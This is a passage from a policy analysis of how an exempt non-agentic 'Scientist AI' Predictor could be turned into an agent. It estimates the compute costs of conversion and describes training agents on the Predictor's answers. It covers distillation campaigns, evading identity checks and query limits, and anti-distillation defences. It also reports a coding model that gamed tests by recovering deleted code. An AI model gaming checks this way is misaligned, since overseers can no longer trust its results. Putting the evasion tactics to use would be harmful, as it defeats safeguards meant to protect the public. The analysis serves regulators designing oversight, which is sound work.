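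The Predictor could even keep its last layer. A program might query the Predictor for the probability that each available action is "the right next step", choose an action at random in proportion to these probabilities, and adjust the Predictor's weights according to the result. The reward formula applies to these probabilities just as it does to a language model's.

A Scientist AI also includes the Explainer, a component that already generates text and can arrange the statements it proposes in a chain, much as a language model reasons step by step. A builder could train the Explainer to propose actions instead of explanations and have the Predictor estimate which proposal would best achieve the goal. This would not change the Predictor's weights, so an exemption that covers only the Predictor would miss the Explainer's new training. Bengio and colleagues require that any trained component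 that chooses tool calls be judged by whether it improves prediction, never by its effects in the world. A regulator could apply the same condition to the Explainer.

The Predictor's knowledge of consequences may also make it easier to convert into an agent. The design requires training it to predict what would happen if the system released a given answer, with substantial weight on questions about harm, because the guardrail depends on those predictions. A builder could use the same estimates to look for harmful actions. The design also requires the Predictor to treat its released answers as interventions, which change the future but are not evidence about the past. If this works, the Predictor would avoid the stock trader's delusion without retraining, at least about its own answers.

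Some critics doubt that a Predictor would understand consequences so well. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that observing correlations can't by itself reveal what causes what, and that models learn new causal relationships by acting. If so, a converted agent would still have much to learn from trial and error. But the Predictor's data would include the results of people's experiments, so it would not depend on passive observation alone.

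Other parts of the design could make conversion harder. Rewards can strengthen the goal-seeking patterns that a language model has learned from human text. Contextualization is supposed to keep these patterns out of the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues would not build it from a language model, since that might carry them over. Still, the Predictor has to know how people pursue goals in order to predict what they will do. Its format would probably add a step and some training to the conversion, but there is little reason to think it would prevent it. LawZero could test this by building a small Predictor and a language model from the same data, fine-tuning both on the same records of actions, and comparing how much training each needs to become equally good at a task.

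### Whether training or use makes an agent

The 2025 Scientist AI paper treats a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained to fit observations has no such preference. Critics have replied with the example of a classifier trained only to rate chess moves by quality. If someone attaches a program that plays the highest-rated move, the combination plays to win, although the classifier's weights haven't changed. On this view, whether a model is an agent depends at least partly on how people use its outputs.

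The reply is that agents are dangerous because training selects their outputs for the results they bring about. A predictor's answer depends on what is true, so if people respond to it differently, the result changes. Self-fulfilling forecasts aside, there is no reason for the predictor to change its answer to restore the old result.

Suppose the program in the chess example plays the lowest-rated move instead. The classifier's ratings stay the same, and the program loses. Now suppose someone trains the classifier further, rewarding it whenever the program wins. The ratings will reverse, with the best moves rated lowest, because the program plays the lowest-rated move.

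Those who hold this view accept that agency comes in degrees. A model becomes more of an agent as its reward depends more on outcomes, as those outcomes lie further in the future, and as it interacts more closely with the world. A model rewarded over several years for a company's share price would be near the most agentic end of the range, and a Predictor near the other. Today's reward-trained language models fall in between, since their tasks are mostly short. Those who hold this view also accept that a program that keeps feeding results back to a predictor could be a dangerous agent. Critics suspect that simpler uses could also create one, such as running whatever code the predictor recommends for a robot.

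A regulator doesn't have to settle the argument, but an exemption needs conditions on both how people use the model and any further training. That training can turn the predictor into an agent without changing the surrounding program or the form of the questions, so an inspector who looked only at use could miss that the answers now serve a goal.

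## What a conversion costs

Turning an exempt Predictor into an agent could cost less than $1,000 in computing or more than $10 million. The cost depends mainly on how good the agent has to be and whether a better agent already exists to imitate.

### From tokens to dollars

The six-operation rule that gives the size of a pre-training run also works for further training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

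Of the six operations that training takes per weight for each token, two compute the model's prediction and four compute how to adjust the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, 10²² FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, because 10²² ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula counts only the active weights. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, so 10²² FLOP would train it on about 45 billion tokens.

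At the rates DeepSeek reports, 10²² FLOP would also cost about $16,000. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. That run used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula, so 10²² FLOP took about 8,100 chip-hours, which DeepSeek assumes cost $2 each. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars, or $10,000 for 10²², which is close enough to the DeepSeek figure for a rough estimate.

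### What generating attempts adds

Reinforcement learning needs more operations per token than imitation because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, on top of the six for training. If the developer also keeps the model close to its original version, the original has to score every token, which adds two more and brings the total to about ten.

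The loss of speed matters more. A model writes its tokens one at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. In the language model training described in *EngGPT2* (2026), the chips ran at well below 10% of their capacity during post-training (all the training after pre-training).

Reward training can perform far fewer operations per chip-hour than pre-training. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3's pre-trained weights by reward training alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run had 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. This took 101,000 chip-hours. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the run used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of what pre-training would have used on the same chips in that time. A regulator who counted only operations would record the run as 0.6% of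 V3's pre-training, although it used 3.8% as many chip-hours.

Agents are slower still, because they must wait for their tools. The search agent in *Glasseek* (2026) made 12,800 attempts in 1,536 chip-hours, or about seven chip-minutes per attempt. R1-Zero took about one chip-minute per answer, although it has four times as many active weights. DeepSeek did little reward training on software engineering because checking each attempt took a long time.

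Failed attempts also add to the cost. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs a thousand attempts, on average, for each success that training can reinforce. Training it to imitate good records first makes successes more frequent, which saves money too.

### How later training compares with the base

DeepSeek's R1 is some evidence that conversion is cheap. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero, create the data for R1 and train R1, and it puts the cost at $294,000. Training V3, the base model, had taken 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million, so the later training cost about 5% as much. During its training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

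But R1 was a reasoning model and a poor agent. It couldn't use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek reported no large improvement over V3 in software engineering. The case shows that a small amount of reward training can greatly change what a predictor does, but not what it costs to turn one into an agent.

The share has also grown since then. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a reinforcement learning budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost, with performance still improving as the budget grew. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, went much further in 2026. It built its coding agent Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, VentureBeat reported. If Kimi K2.5 cost about as much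 to train as DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar number of active weights, Cursor spent roughly $17 million. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, put Cursor's share of the computing at 85% for the next version, Composer 2.5.

Later training has therefore ranged from about 2% of pre-training, for EngGPT2, to more than five times as much. These companies chose how much to spend on a product, so the figures don't show the minimum a conversion needs.

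Some of Cursor's spending went on training the model to predict, rather than to act. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long stage of further pre-training on text that was mostly code, before any reinforcement learning. A developer with an exemption might be allowed to do the same training openly, and someone who later converted the model would not have to pay for it.

To test what this stage contributed, Cursor also gave copies of a smaller model three different amounts of further pre-training, then put each through the same fine-tuning and reward training. The copies that had become better at predicting code received higher rewards, which is direct evidence that a better predictor makes a better agent.

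### A usable agent for a few thousand dollars

A usable agent completes enough of its tasks for someone to want to run it, even if much better agents exist. The best-documented cheap example is SERA, a coding agent from the Allen Institute for AI. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (*SERA*, 2026) built it from Qwen 3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, without reinforcement learning.

Shen and colleagues had a stronger model, the teacher, produce the training records. They gave the teacher a randomly chosen function from a real codebase and told it vaguely that something was wrong with the function. The teacher made a change and then described it in the style of a request to a programmer. In a second session, it saw only the description and tried to reproduce the change. Earlier methods checked each record by running software tests. Shen and colleagues instead compared the two changes line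 by line, and found that records failing even this check trained the model just as well. An incorrect solution can still teach a model how to navigate a codebase and edit files.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The original Qwen model solved 24.4% of them and SERA solved 49.5%. Beating earlier fully open agents cost about $2,000, including generating the records. Matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong open model that solved 50.0%, would cost an estimated $9,000.

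That match holds only when the models' context is limited to about 32,000 tokens. With twice that, SERA solved 54.2% and Devstral 59.1%. With 256,000 tokens, Devstral reached 68.0%. A builder who wanted an agent for long tasks would need longer training records, and so more computing power.

Shen and colleagues also trained models for a single codebase on 8,000 records, at a cost of about $1,300. Each record had at most about 32,000 tokens and was used three times, so the training itself took at most 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 1.5% of 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would start under MIRI's draft treaty.

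Agents that search the web have been similarly cheap. The agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) cost about $1,700, nearly all of it for reinforcement learning, and performed competitively with an earlier agent that cost more than $30,000. Most of the saving came from more detailed scoring, which let the model learn in 140 steps instead of 1,900. Glasseek's agent, built on a model with nine billion weights, took a total of about 1,800 chip-hours, or about $3,600 at $2 per chip-hour. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a reward-training run for an agent with eight billion weights took about 290 chip-hours.

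Conversion is therefore cheap for models of this size. But SERA's low cost depended on having a teacher model to imitate. Shen and colleagues note that a student can't go far beyond its teacher, so someone who wanted an agent better than any existing one would probably need reinforcement learning. A ban on agents would not remove the cheap method, because open agents already exist and the SERA team has published more than 200,000 records.

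### Getting close to the frontier

A frontier agent is one that performs about as well as the best available. Composer 2 came close to that level in March 2026. Cursor's own benchmark uses tasks from its engineers' working sessions. On it, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9%.

Some of that gain may come from familiarity with Cursor's software. Cursor trained Composer 2 to work inside its own editor and tested both models there. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's software but 73.0% in Moonshot's own tests, and Composer 2 scored 73.7%. The improvement is nearly nine points or less than one, depending on which Kimi score is the right comparison. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Composer 2 scored about eleven points higher than Kimi did even in Moonshot's tests.

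Cursor later trained a new version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training with 25 times as many artificial tasks, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built on newer Kimi models. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports raising Kimi K2.7's score on FrontierCode, Cognition's coding benchmark, from 30.1% to 42.3%. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports a smaller gain for Kimi K3, from 44.2% to 50.0%. The resulting model, SWE-2, scored within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and a little over three points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

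The gap was far wider on Terminal-Bench 4, a newer and harder test. SWE-2 scored 27.3%, up from Kimi K3's 21.5%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. An agent can therefore nearly match the best models on one kind of work and be far behind on another, so a regulator can't use a single benchmark score to judge how capable a converted model is.

| Result | Starting model | Added training | Known cost | Score before and after |
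|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Rewards for correct answers | $202,000 | AIME 2024 mathematics: 15.6% → 77.9% |
| SERA-32B (2026) | Qwen 3-32B | Imitation of a stronger agent | $2,000 to beat earlier open agents; $9,000 estimated for about 50% | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4% → 49.5% |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | More pre-training on code, then rewards | About three times the base's computing | Cursor's benchmark: 36.0% → 61.3% |
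| SWE-1.7 (2026) | Kimi K2.7 | Rewards for coding tasks | – | FrontierCode 1.1: 30.1% → 42.3% |
| SWE-2 (2026) | Kimi K3 | Rewards for coding tasks | – | FrontierCode 1.1: 44.2% → 50.0% |

One reason that the last stretch costs so much is the way returns to reward training diminish. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) drew on more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments to find a curve that predicts the results of long runs from short ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the formula:

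reward = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computing used, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts with a 20% success rate and has a ceiling of 60%, which more of the same training cannot raise. If C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1, the model reaches 40% after 10,000 chip-hours and 56% after 90,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the first 20 percentage points cost $20,000 and the next 16 cost $160,000.

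A better starting model needs less compute to become a capable agent. In the same experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then overtook a model with eight billion weights, using a sixth of the reward-training compute. The regulator should therefore expect the compute needed to reach any given level of agent ability to fall as exempt Predictors get stronger. If an exempt Predictor were much more capable than the models behind today's agents, even a brief and clumsy conversion might produce an agent more capable than today's best.

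### People, tasks and failed runs

Published costs usually cover only the final run. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure leaves out its earlier experiments on a smaller model. A research team normally needs many runs to find settings that work. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026), which compares ways of training agents, used 132 runs and about 12,100 chip-hours. The runs averaged 92 chip-hours each, or less than $200, but the whole study would cost $24,000 at the same price per chip-hour.

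Reinforcement learning is also easy to get wrong. Cursor found that doing one arithmetic step faster but less exactly made training break down after roughly a hundred updates. Pan and colleagues describe runs in which a strong model stopped trying new approaches and its reward levelled off within a few hundred steps. Shen and colleagues chose imitation partly because their team had only three researchers and 32 chips, while recent papers on reinforcement learning for coding agents averaged twelve or more authors. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, three engineers cost $60,000 a month, more than six times the $9,000 SERA budget.

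The model also needs somewhere to practise. For a coding agent, this means a separate virtual computer for each attempt, with the project installed and a way to score the result. Cursor's system could manage hundreds of thousands of these in one cluster and start more than 500 a second. Cursor also ran a private copy of the servers behind its editor so the tools would behave as they do for customers. A small group would find this hard to copy, but Cursor generated the attempts with a service rented from another company, so a builder doesn't have to own everything.

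Writing the tasks is cheaper than running them. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes how language models can write the rules and databases for a simulated workplace, then create tasks that a program can check. Each itemised step used at most ¥1.61 of model time, or about 23 US cents. Making the scoring reliable is the difficult part. Cursor's Composer 2.5 learned to recover deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to notice. A builder who doesn't catch such tricks may pay for an agent that is good only at passing the tests. That agent would be less useful to the builder, but it could still be dangerous.

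### What the starting models had already learned

None of the agents in the table began as a pure predictor. Kimi K2.7 and K3 had been through extensive reinforcement learning, so Cognition was improving agents that already worked. Shen and colleagues picked Qwen 3-32B because it was good at calling tools, and it could solve nearly a quarter of the test problems before they trained it.

R1-Zero is the closest example to a conversion from scratch, since DeepSeek trained it directly from V3's pre-trained weights. But V3's pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code with worked reasoning, and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the reasoning in that data enabled V3 to produce plausible solutions, which reward training could then select from.

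A Scientist AI would learn from much of the same material, but contextualization would label it differently. The Predictor might learn that a certain program issued a certain command and that the tests then passed. It would learn what a successful session looks like without being trained to write one. How much of that training it would need is unknown. The choice of starting model can affect the result. Training on SWE-smith, an earlier collection of training records, brought Qwen 2.5-32B to 32.6% on SWE-bench Verified but the newer Qwen 3-32B only to 25.6%.

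A developer could try to make conversion harder by leaving all records of AI agents out of the Predictor's training data. This would give the public little protection if someone building an agent from the Predictor could add such records back, and 8,000 published records are enough to start with.

### An estimate for an exempted Predictor

Suppose a developer trained a Predictor with 100 billion weights, all active, on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, the training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at DeepSeek's speed and price. Suppose also that the builder has the weights and replaces the last layer so that the model can write text.

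To convert the model by imitation, the builder trains it on 8,000 published records of 32,000 tokens each, going through them three times. This takes 770 million tokens and 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and costs about $750. The cost rises to about $24,000 if the builder needs ten runs to get it right and the model first needs 17 billion tokens (a guess) of practice at writing text.

To improve on the records, the builder adds 50,000 to 500,000 rewarded attempts of 30,000 tokens each. That range lies between Glasseek's 12,800 attempts and R1-Zero's 5.3 million. If the training takes ten operations per weight and runs at a sixth of the pre-training speed, the attempts cost $15,000 to $146,000 per run. The upper estimate allows for four runs.

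The estimate for an agent near the frontier uses the range that companies have reported for later training. The low end is DeepSeek's, at 10% of the pre-training cost, and the high end is Cursor's, at three times the compute used to train the base model.

| Target | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| An agent that imitates published records | $750 to $24,000 |
| A usable agent improved by rewards | $15,000 to $600,000 |
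| An agent near the frontier | $1 million to $30 million |

These figures leave out salaries, practice environments and the cost of getting the weights. They also assume that the Predictor is about as strong a starting point as the models in the documented cases. The estimate in the middle row may be several times too low for agents with slow tools, because it allows only nine chip-minutes per attempt, and Glasseek's much smaller model took seven. Keeping the Predictor's original last layer, which needs about 17 queries per token, would make the reward training about 17 times as expensive.

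The builder also needs enough chips to hold the model during training. Training every weight with the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, that is 1.6 terabytes, or all the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte chips. Training an adapter instead would take much less memory.

These estimates will also go out of date. MIRI cites research finding that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If the same rate applied to further training, the $600,000 conversion would cost about $67,000 two years later.

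## Training a separate agent on the predictor's answers

Guarding the Predictor's weights doesn't prevent someone from buying its answers and training a separate agent on them. They can use the answers as examples for the agent to copy, as a score it learns to raise, or as a simulated world in which it practises.

### Copying the answers

To copy the Predictor, a builder asks it a great many questions and trains a student model to give the same answers. If the Predictor gives a statement the probability *p* and the student gives it *q*, the standard loss is:

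loss = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The loss is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. It doesn't depend on the effects of the student's answers, so imitation alone produces another predictor.

The copy still matters to a regulator because the builder now has weights with no guardrail and can train them further into an agent. But this is worth the effort only if the Predictor knows things that open-weight models don't. Otherwise the builder could start from an open-weight model.

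Training a student model on the Predictor's answers directly produces an agent only if the questions are about what someone would do. If a builder repeatedly asks which command a skilled engineer would type next, the answers are records of actions, and a student trained on them learns to act. The Predictor is an inconvenient source of such records, since the SERA team's records are free.

### Using the answers as a score

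Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a Predictor can supply one. Researchers who train agents often want to know the action value, which is the average result to expect if the agent takes a certain action in a certain situation. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the action value is the probability of success. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes training a model to estimate this probability for each step of a task. Instead of training such a model, a customer could ask the Predictor how likely the agent is to reach the goal if it takes a certain action now.

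Suppose the new model is considering four actions, and the Predictor gives them a 15%, 20%, 35% and 50% chance of success. The average is 30%, so training makes the new model more likely to choose the last two and less likely to choose the first two. The Predictor only estimates probabilities, but the new model learns to choose actions for their expected results, which makes it an agent.

Such scores can be more useful than ordinary rewards. Even if an agent failed at every attempt, a Predictor could give the highest score to the attempt that came closest, so the agent would still have something to learn from. A Predictor could also score attempts at goals that no program can check during training, such as getting a customer to renew a contract next year.

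The builder has to specify who acts after the first move, because an action that would succeed if an expert took over may fail if the half-trained agent continues. This happens in the card game that Douglas and colleagues used to explain predictor-policy incoherence.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a success estimate can improve robot models trained only to copy recorded movements. The researchers fitted a simple formula that estimated the chance of success from a model's internal activity. A program then sampled several possible movements and used the estimate to choose among them. This raised the success rate on a plate-pushing task from 26.7% to 44.3% without changing the robot model's weights. The method helped on a second task but not on every task. The researchers needed access to the model's internal activity, whereas a Predictor's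 customers would receive the estimate directly.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes WMRL, a system for automated AI research that trains a language model on predicted results. The model proposes an experiment, a second language model with fixed weights predicts how it will turn out, and the first model receives that prediction as its reward. The first model may therefore learn to propose experiments that the predictor overrates. To correct for this, WMRL runs some of the experiments at every training step and uses the real results to rescale the predictions. A builder who used a Predictor would probably need a similar correction, and so some access to the real task.

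A commercial developer seems to have already used another company's model as a scorer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. Claude is not a Predictor, but the grading did not require access to its weights.

### Using the answers as a simulated world

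*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) calls the availability and variety of practice environments a fundamental bottleneck in training agents. A model that predicts the results of actions can stand in for the real environment. In the terms of the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed language model can supply both the next state of the world and the reward.

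Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, using a language model to simulate the feedback from software tools instead of building a real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used a language model trained specifically to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web browsers, Android phones and command lines. Agents that practised in the simulation did better than agents trained only in real environments. The researchers attribute this to being able to add targeted difficulties to the simulation, which prepared agents for cases that seldom come up in real environments.

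These simulators write text, which is slow with a Predictor because each token takes about 17 queries. A 200-token response from a simulated program would take about 3,400 queries, and an episode of 50 such steps would take about 170,000. A builder would do better to have an ordinary language model draft four possible responses and ask the Predictor how likely each one is. This takes four queries per step, about as many as scoring four actions. No published experiment has tested either method with a Scientist AI.

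### How many queries an agent needs

Suppose a builder runs a million practice episodes of 50 steps each, and has the Predictor score four candidate actions at every step:

1,000,000 × 50 × 4 = 200,000,000 queries

Over 30 days, this comes to about 77 queries a second. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported was much smaller. Anthropic claimed that operators linked to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about seven exchanges a second, or about 26 per account per day. With the same number of accounts, the agent-builder would need about 270 queries per account per day.

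A provider that looked at total traffic would notice 77 extra queries a second, unless it had many large customers. An insurer pricing millions of policies, for example, might send that many. The content of the queries would be more suspicious than their volume, because they would come in groups of four, identical except for the proposed action, and all would concern the same goal.

But a builder has good reasons to send fewer queries. The earlier estimate for a usable agent assumed 50,000 to 500,000 rewarded attempts. If the Predictor scored each attempt only once, at the end, even 500,000 attempts would need only about one query every five seconds for a month.

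A builder who wants a score for every step can train a cheaper model to give most of them. Suppose the builder buys the predictor's scores for 1% of 200 million actions, or two million, and trains a small model to match them. The small model then scores the other 198 million. As the agent improves, it gets into situations the small model hasn't seen, so the builder buys more scores ten times, 100,000 each time. The total is three million queries, or a little over one a second for 30 days. Spread over 25,000 accounts, that is four a day from each, which would look like ordinary use.

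The 1% is a guess, and the share could be much larger for a complicated task. Still, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges, and grading was just one of its purposes.

The developer that holds the exemption can query the Predictor without an account. For a Predictor with 100 billion weights, reading 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so 200 million queries of that length take 4 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed and price DeepSeek reported for its pre-training, that costs about $64,000. The Predictor's training record would not show these queries, because they don't train the Predictor. The terms of an exemption should therefore cover the developer's own use of the answers and require logs of internal queries as well as customers' queries, though these logs would not include queries run on a stolen copy of the weights.

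### The dispute over distillation in 2026

Large AI companies already face customers who collect their models' answers in bulk. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. All three campaigns targeted Claude's skills as an agent and a programmer. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security.

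On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling frontier AI models in a joint advisory. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said billions of tokens had been taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and called this the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but presented no direct evidence that it directed them.

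The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, cost estimates based on V3 are too low for a builder who has no other model to distill. But most of the models the advisory lists as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3 and R1, so their answers can only have gone into later versions.

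The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting with US officials, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

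The American companies can count exchanges in their own logs but can't see what another company did with the answers, so the counts are better supported than any claim about how much the answers contributed to Chinese models. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls that would slow them down.

For an exemption, the counts matter more than the rest of the dispute because they show that customers with false identities can collect tens of millions of answers from a company that is trying to stop them. A small collection can also be useful. Reuters reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model.

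### Identity checks and query limits

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that has adapted to them. Intermediaries supply foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents. If these fail, the intermediaries travel to poorer countries and pay real people to complete the checks in person. Resellers known as transfer stations then sell access to American models for 70% to 90% less than the official price.

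Transfer stations also sell logs of their customers' questions and answers. A builder who wants only to copy the Predictor could buy these logs instead of querying it. The logs would be less useful for scoring, because the builder needs scores for the new agent's own actions.

Query limits have the same weakness as identity checks. If a provider allowed 100 queries per account per day, 25,000 accounts could send 2.5 million a day, enough to finish the three-million-query plan in just over a day and the 200-million-query plan in 80 days. An honest laboratory with one account would need 100 days to rank 10,000 hypotheses.

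Looking for coordination between accounts sometimes works better. Anthropic found shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests.

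The provider of an exempt Predictor could be stricter than a chatbot company by serving only institutions it has verified in person and requiring them to state how they will use the answers. This would exclude most of the grey market, along with most of the public. A verified institution could still misuse the answers, but the provider would know whom to investigate.

### Changing text to hinder a student

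Providers can also change the answers so that a student learns less from them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines the aim as greatly reducing the student's accuracy while reducing the teacher's very little.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested how close simple defences come to this. A teacher language model with 14 billion weights answered 10,000 questions. Jiang altered the answers, then trained a student model with seven billion weights on them. The table gives both models' scores on a mathematics test. The teacher's score shows how well the defended service would work for honest users.

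| Defence | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrasing of every answer | 69.4% | about 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | about 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | about 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that did much harm to the student, and it harmed honest users even more. None of the defences noticeably reduced the student's programming skill. In the other rows of Jiang's table, honest users lost more than the student did. The table doesn't include the student's score before distillation, so it's hard to tell how much the student had gained from the teacher.

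If a Predictor returns only a probability, the provider has no reasoning to withhold. The full Scientist AI can also return the intermediate statements that its Explainer proposed, and a provider could withhold those from untrusted customers. That would do little to hinder a builder who only wants scores for training an agent, and it would leave honest customers with no way to check how the system reached its answer.

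*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a more selective method. The provider uses its own small student model to estimate which words would most harm a student trained on them, then makes the teacher choose those words more often. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the method cut a student's accuracy by about 40% when the provider accepted a loss of about 20% in the teacher's accuracy. The student ended up worse than if it had not trained on the answers. Making the teacher's word choices more random barely affected the student, even when the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy.

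In practice, builders can respond to a defence. The method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style of the teacher's reasoning, and it still worked after a paraphrasing program was used to clean up the text. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, considered a student that gives more weight to the most useful examples, and concluded that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

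Watermarks are meant to detect copying, not prevent it. The provider slightly biases the teacher's choice of words, hoping that a student trained on its answers will pick up the bias and can then be traced to the teacher. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested several watermarks, and one produced no signal in any condition, even when the attacker had not rewritten the answers. A Predictor's probability could carry a watermark only in its last digits, and a builder could remove it by rounding.

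### Changing the probabilities

The experiments closest to a defended Predictor used image classifiers, which return a probability for each possible label. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapted antidistillation sampling to these classifiers. The method distorts the probabilities as much as it can without changing which label is most probable. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 labels, a student model trained on the distorted probabilities was 17.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the true probabilities. The teacher's accuracy did not change, because it was measured using only the most probable label.

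A builder can get around this by ignoring the probabilities and training the student only on the predictor's first choice. A student trained this way scored 17.1 points higher than the one trained on distorted probabilities. Together, the two results imply that ignoring the probabilities lowered the student's score by only about 0.3 points.

The method would also ruin a Predictor's product. A statement has only two possible labels, true and false, so the defence could turn a 5% chance of rain into 45% without changing the first choice. By Ullah and Khojasteh's measure this costs honest users nothing, but a customer who pays for calibrated probabilities has lost what they paid for. (Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, statements given a 5% chance turn out to be true about 5% of the time.)

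Rounding is less drastic, and how much accuracy it loses depends on the question. If the provider rounds to the nearest 10%, the average squared error rises by about 0.0008. For everyday forecasts this loss is small, since always answering 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25.

Rounding can hide large relative differences between the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a hospital asks how likely a patient is to suffer a fatal reaction, and the Predictor estimates 0.1% without a drug and 0.4% with it. The drug roughly quadruples the odds of death, but both numbers round to 0%, even to the nearest whole percent. The Scientist AI guardrail uses this kind of difference, measured in log-odds. The provider can run its own guardrail before rounding, but a customer who uses the Predictor to check another AI system's actions has only the rounded numbers.

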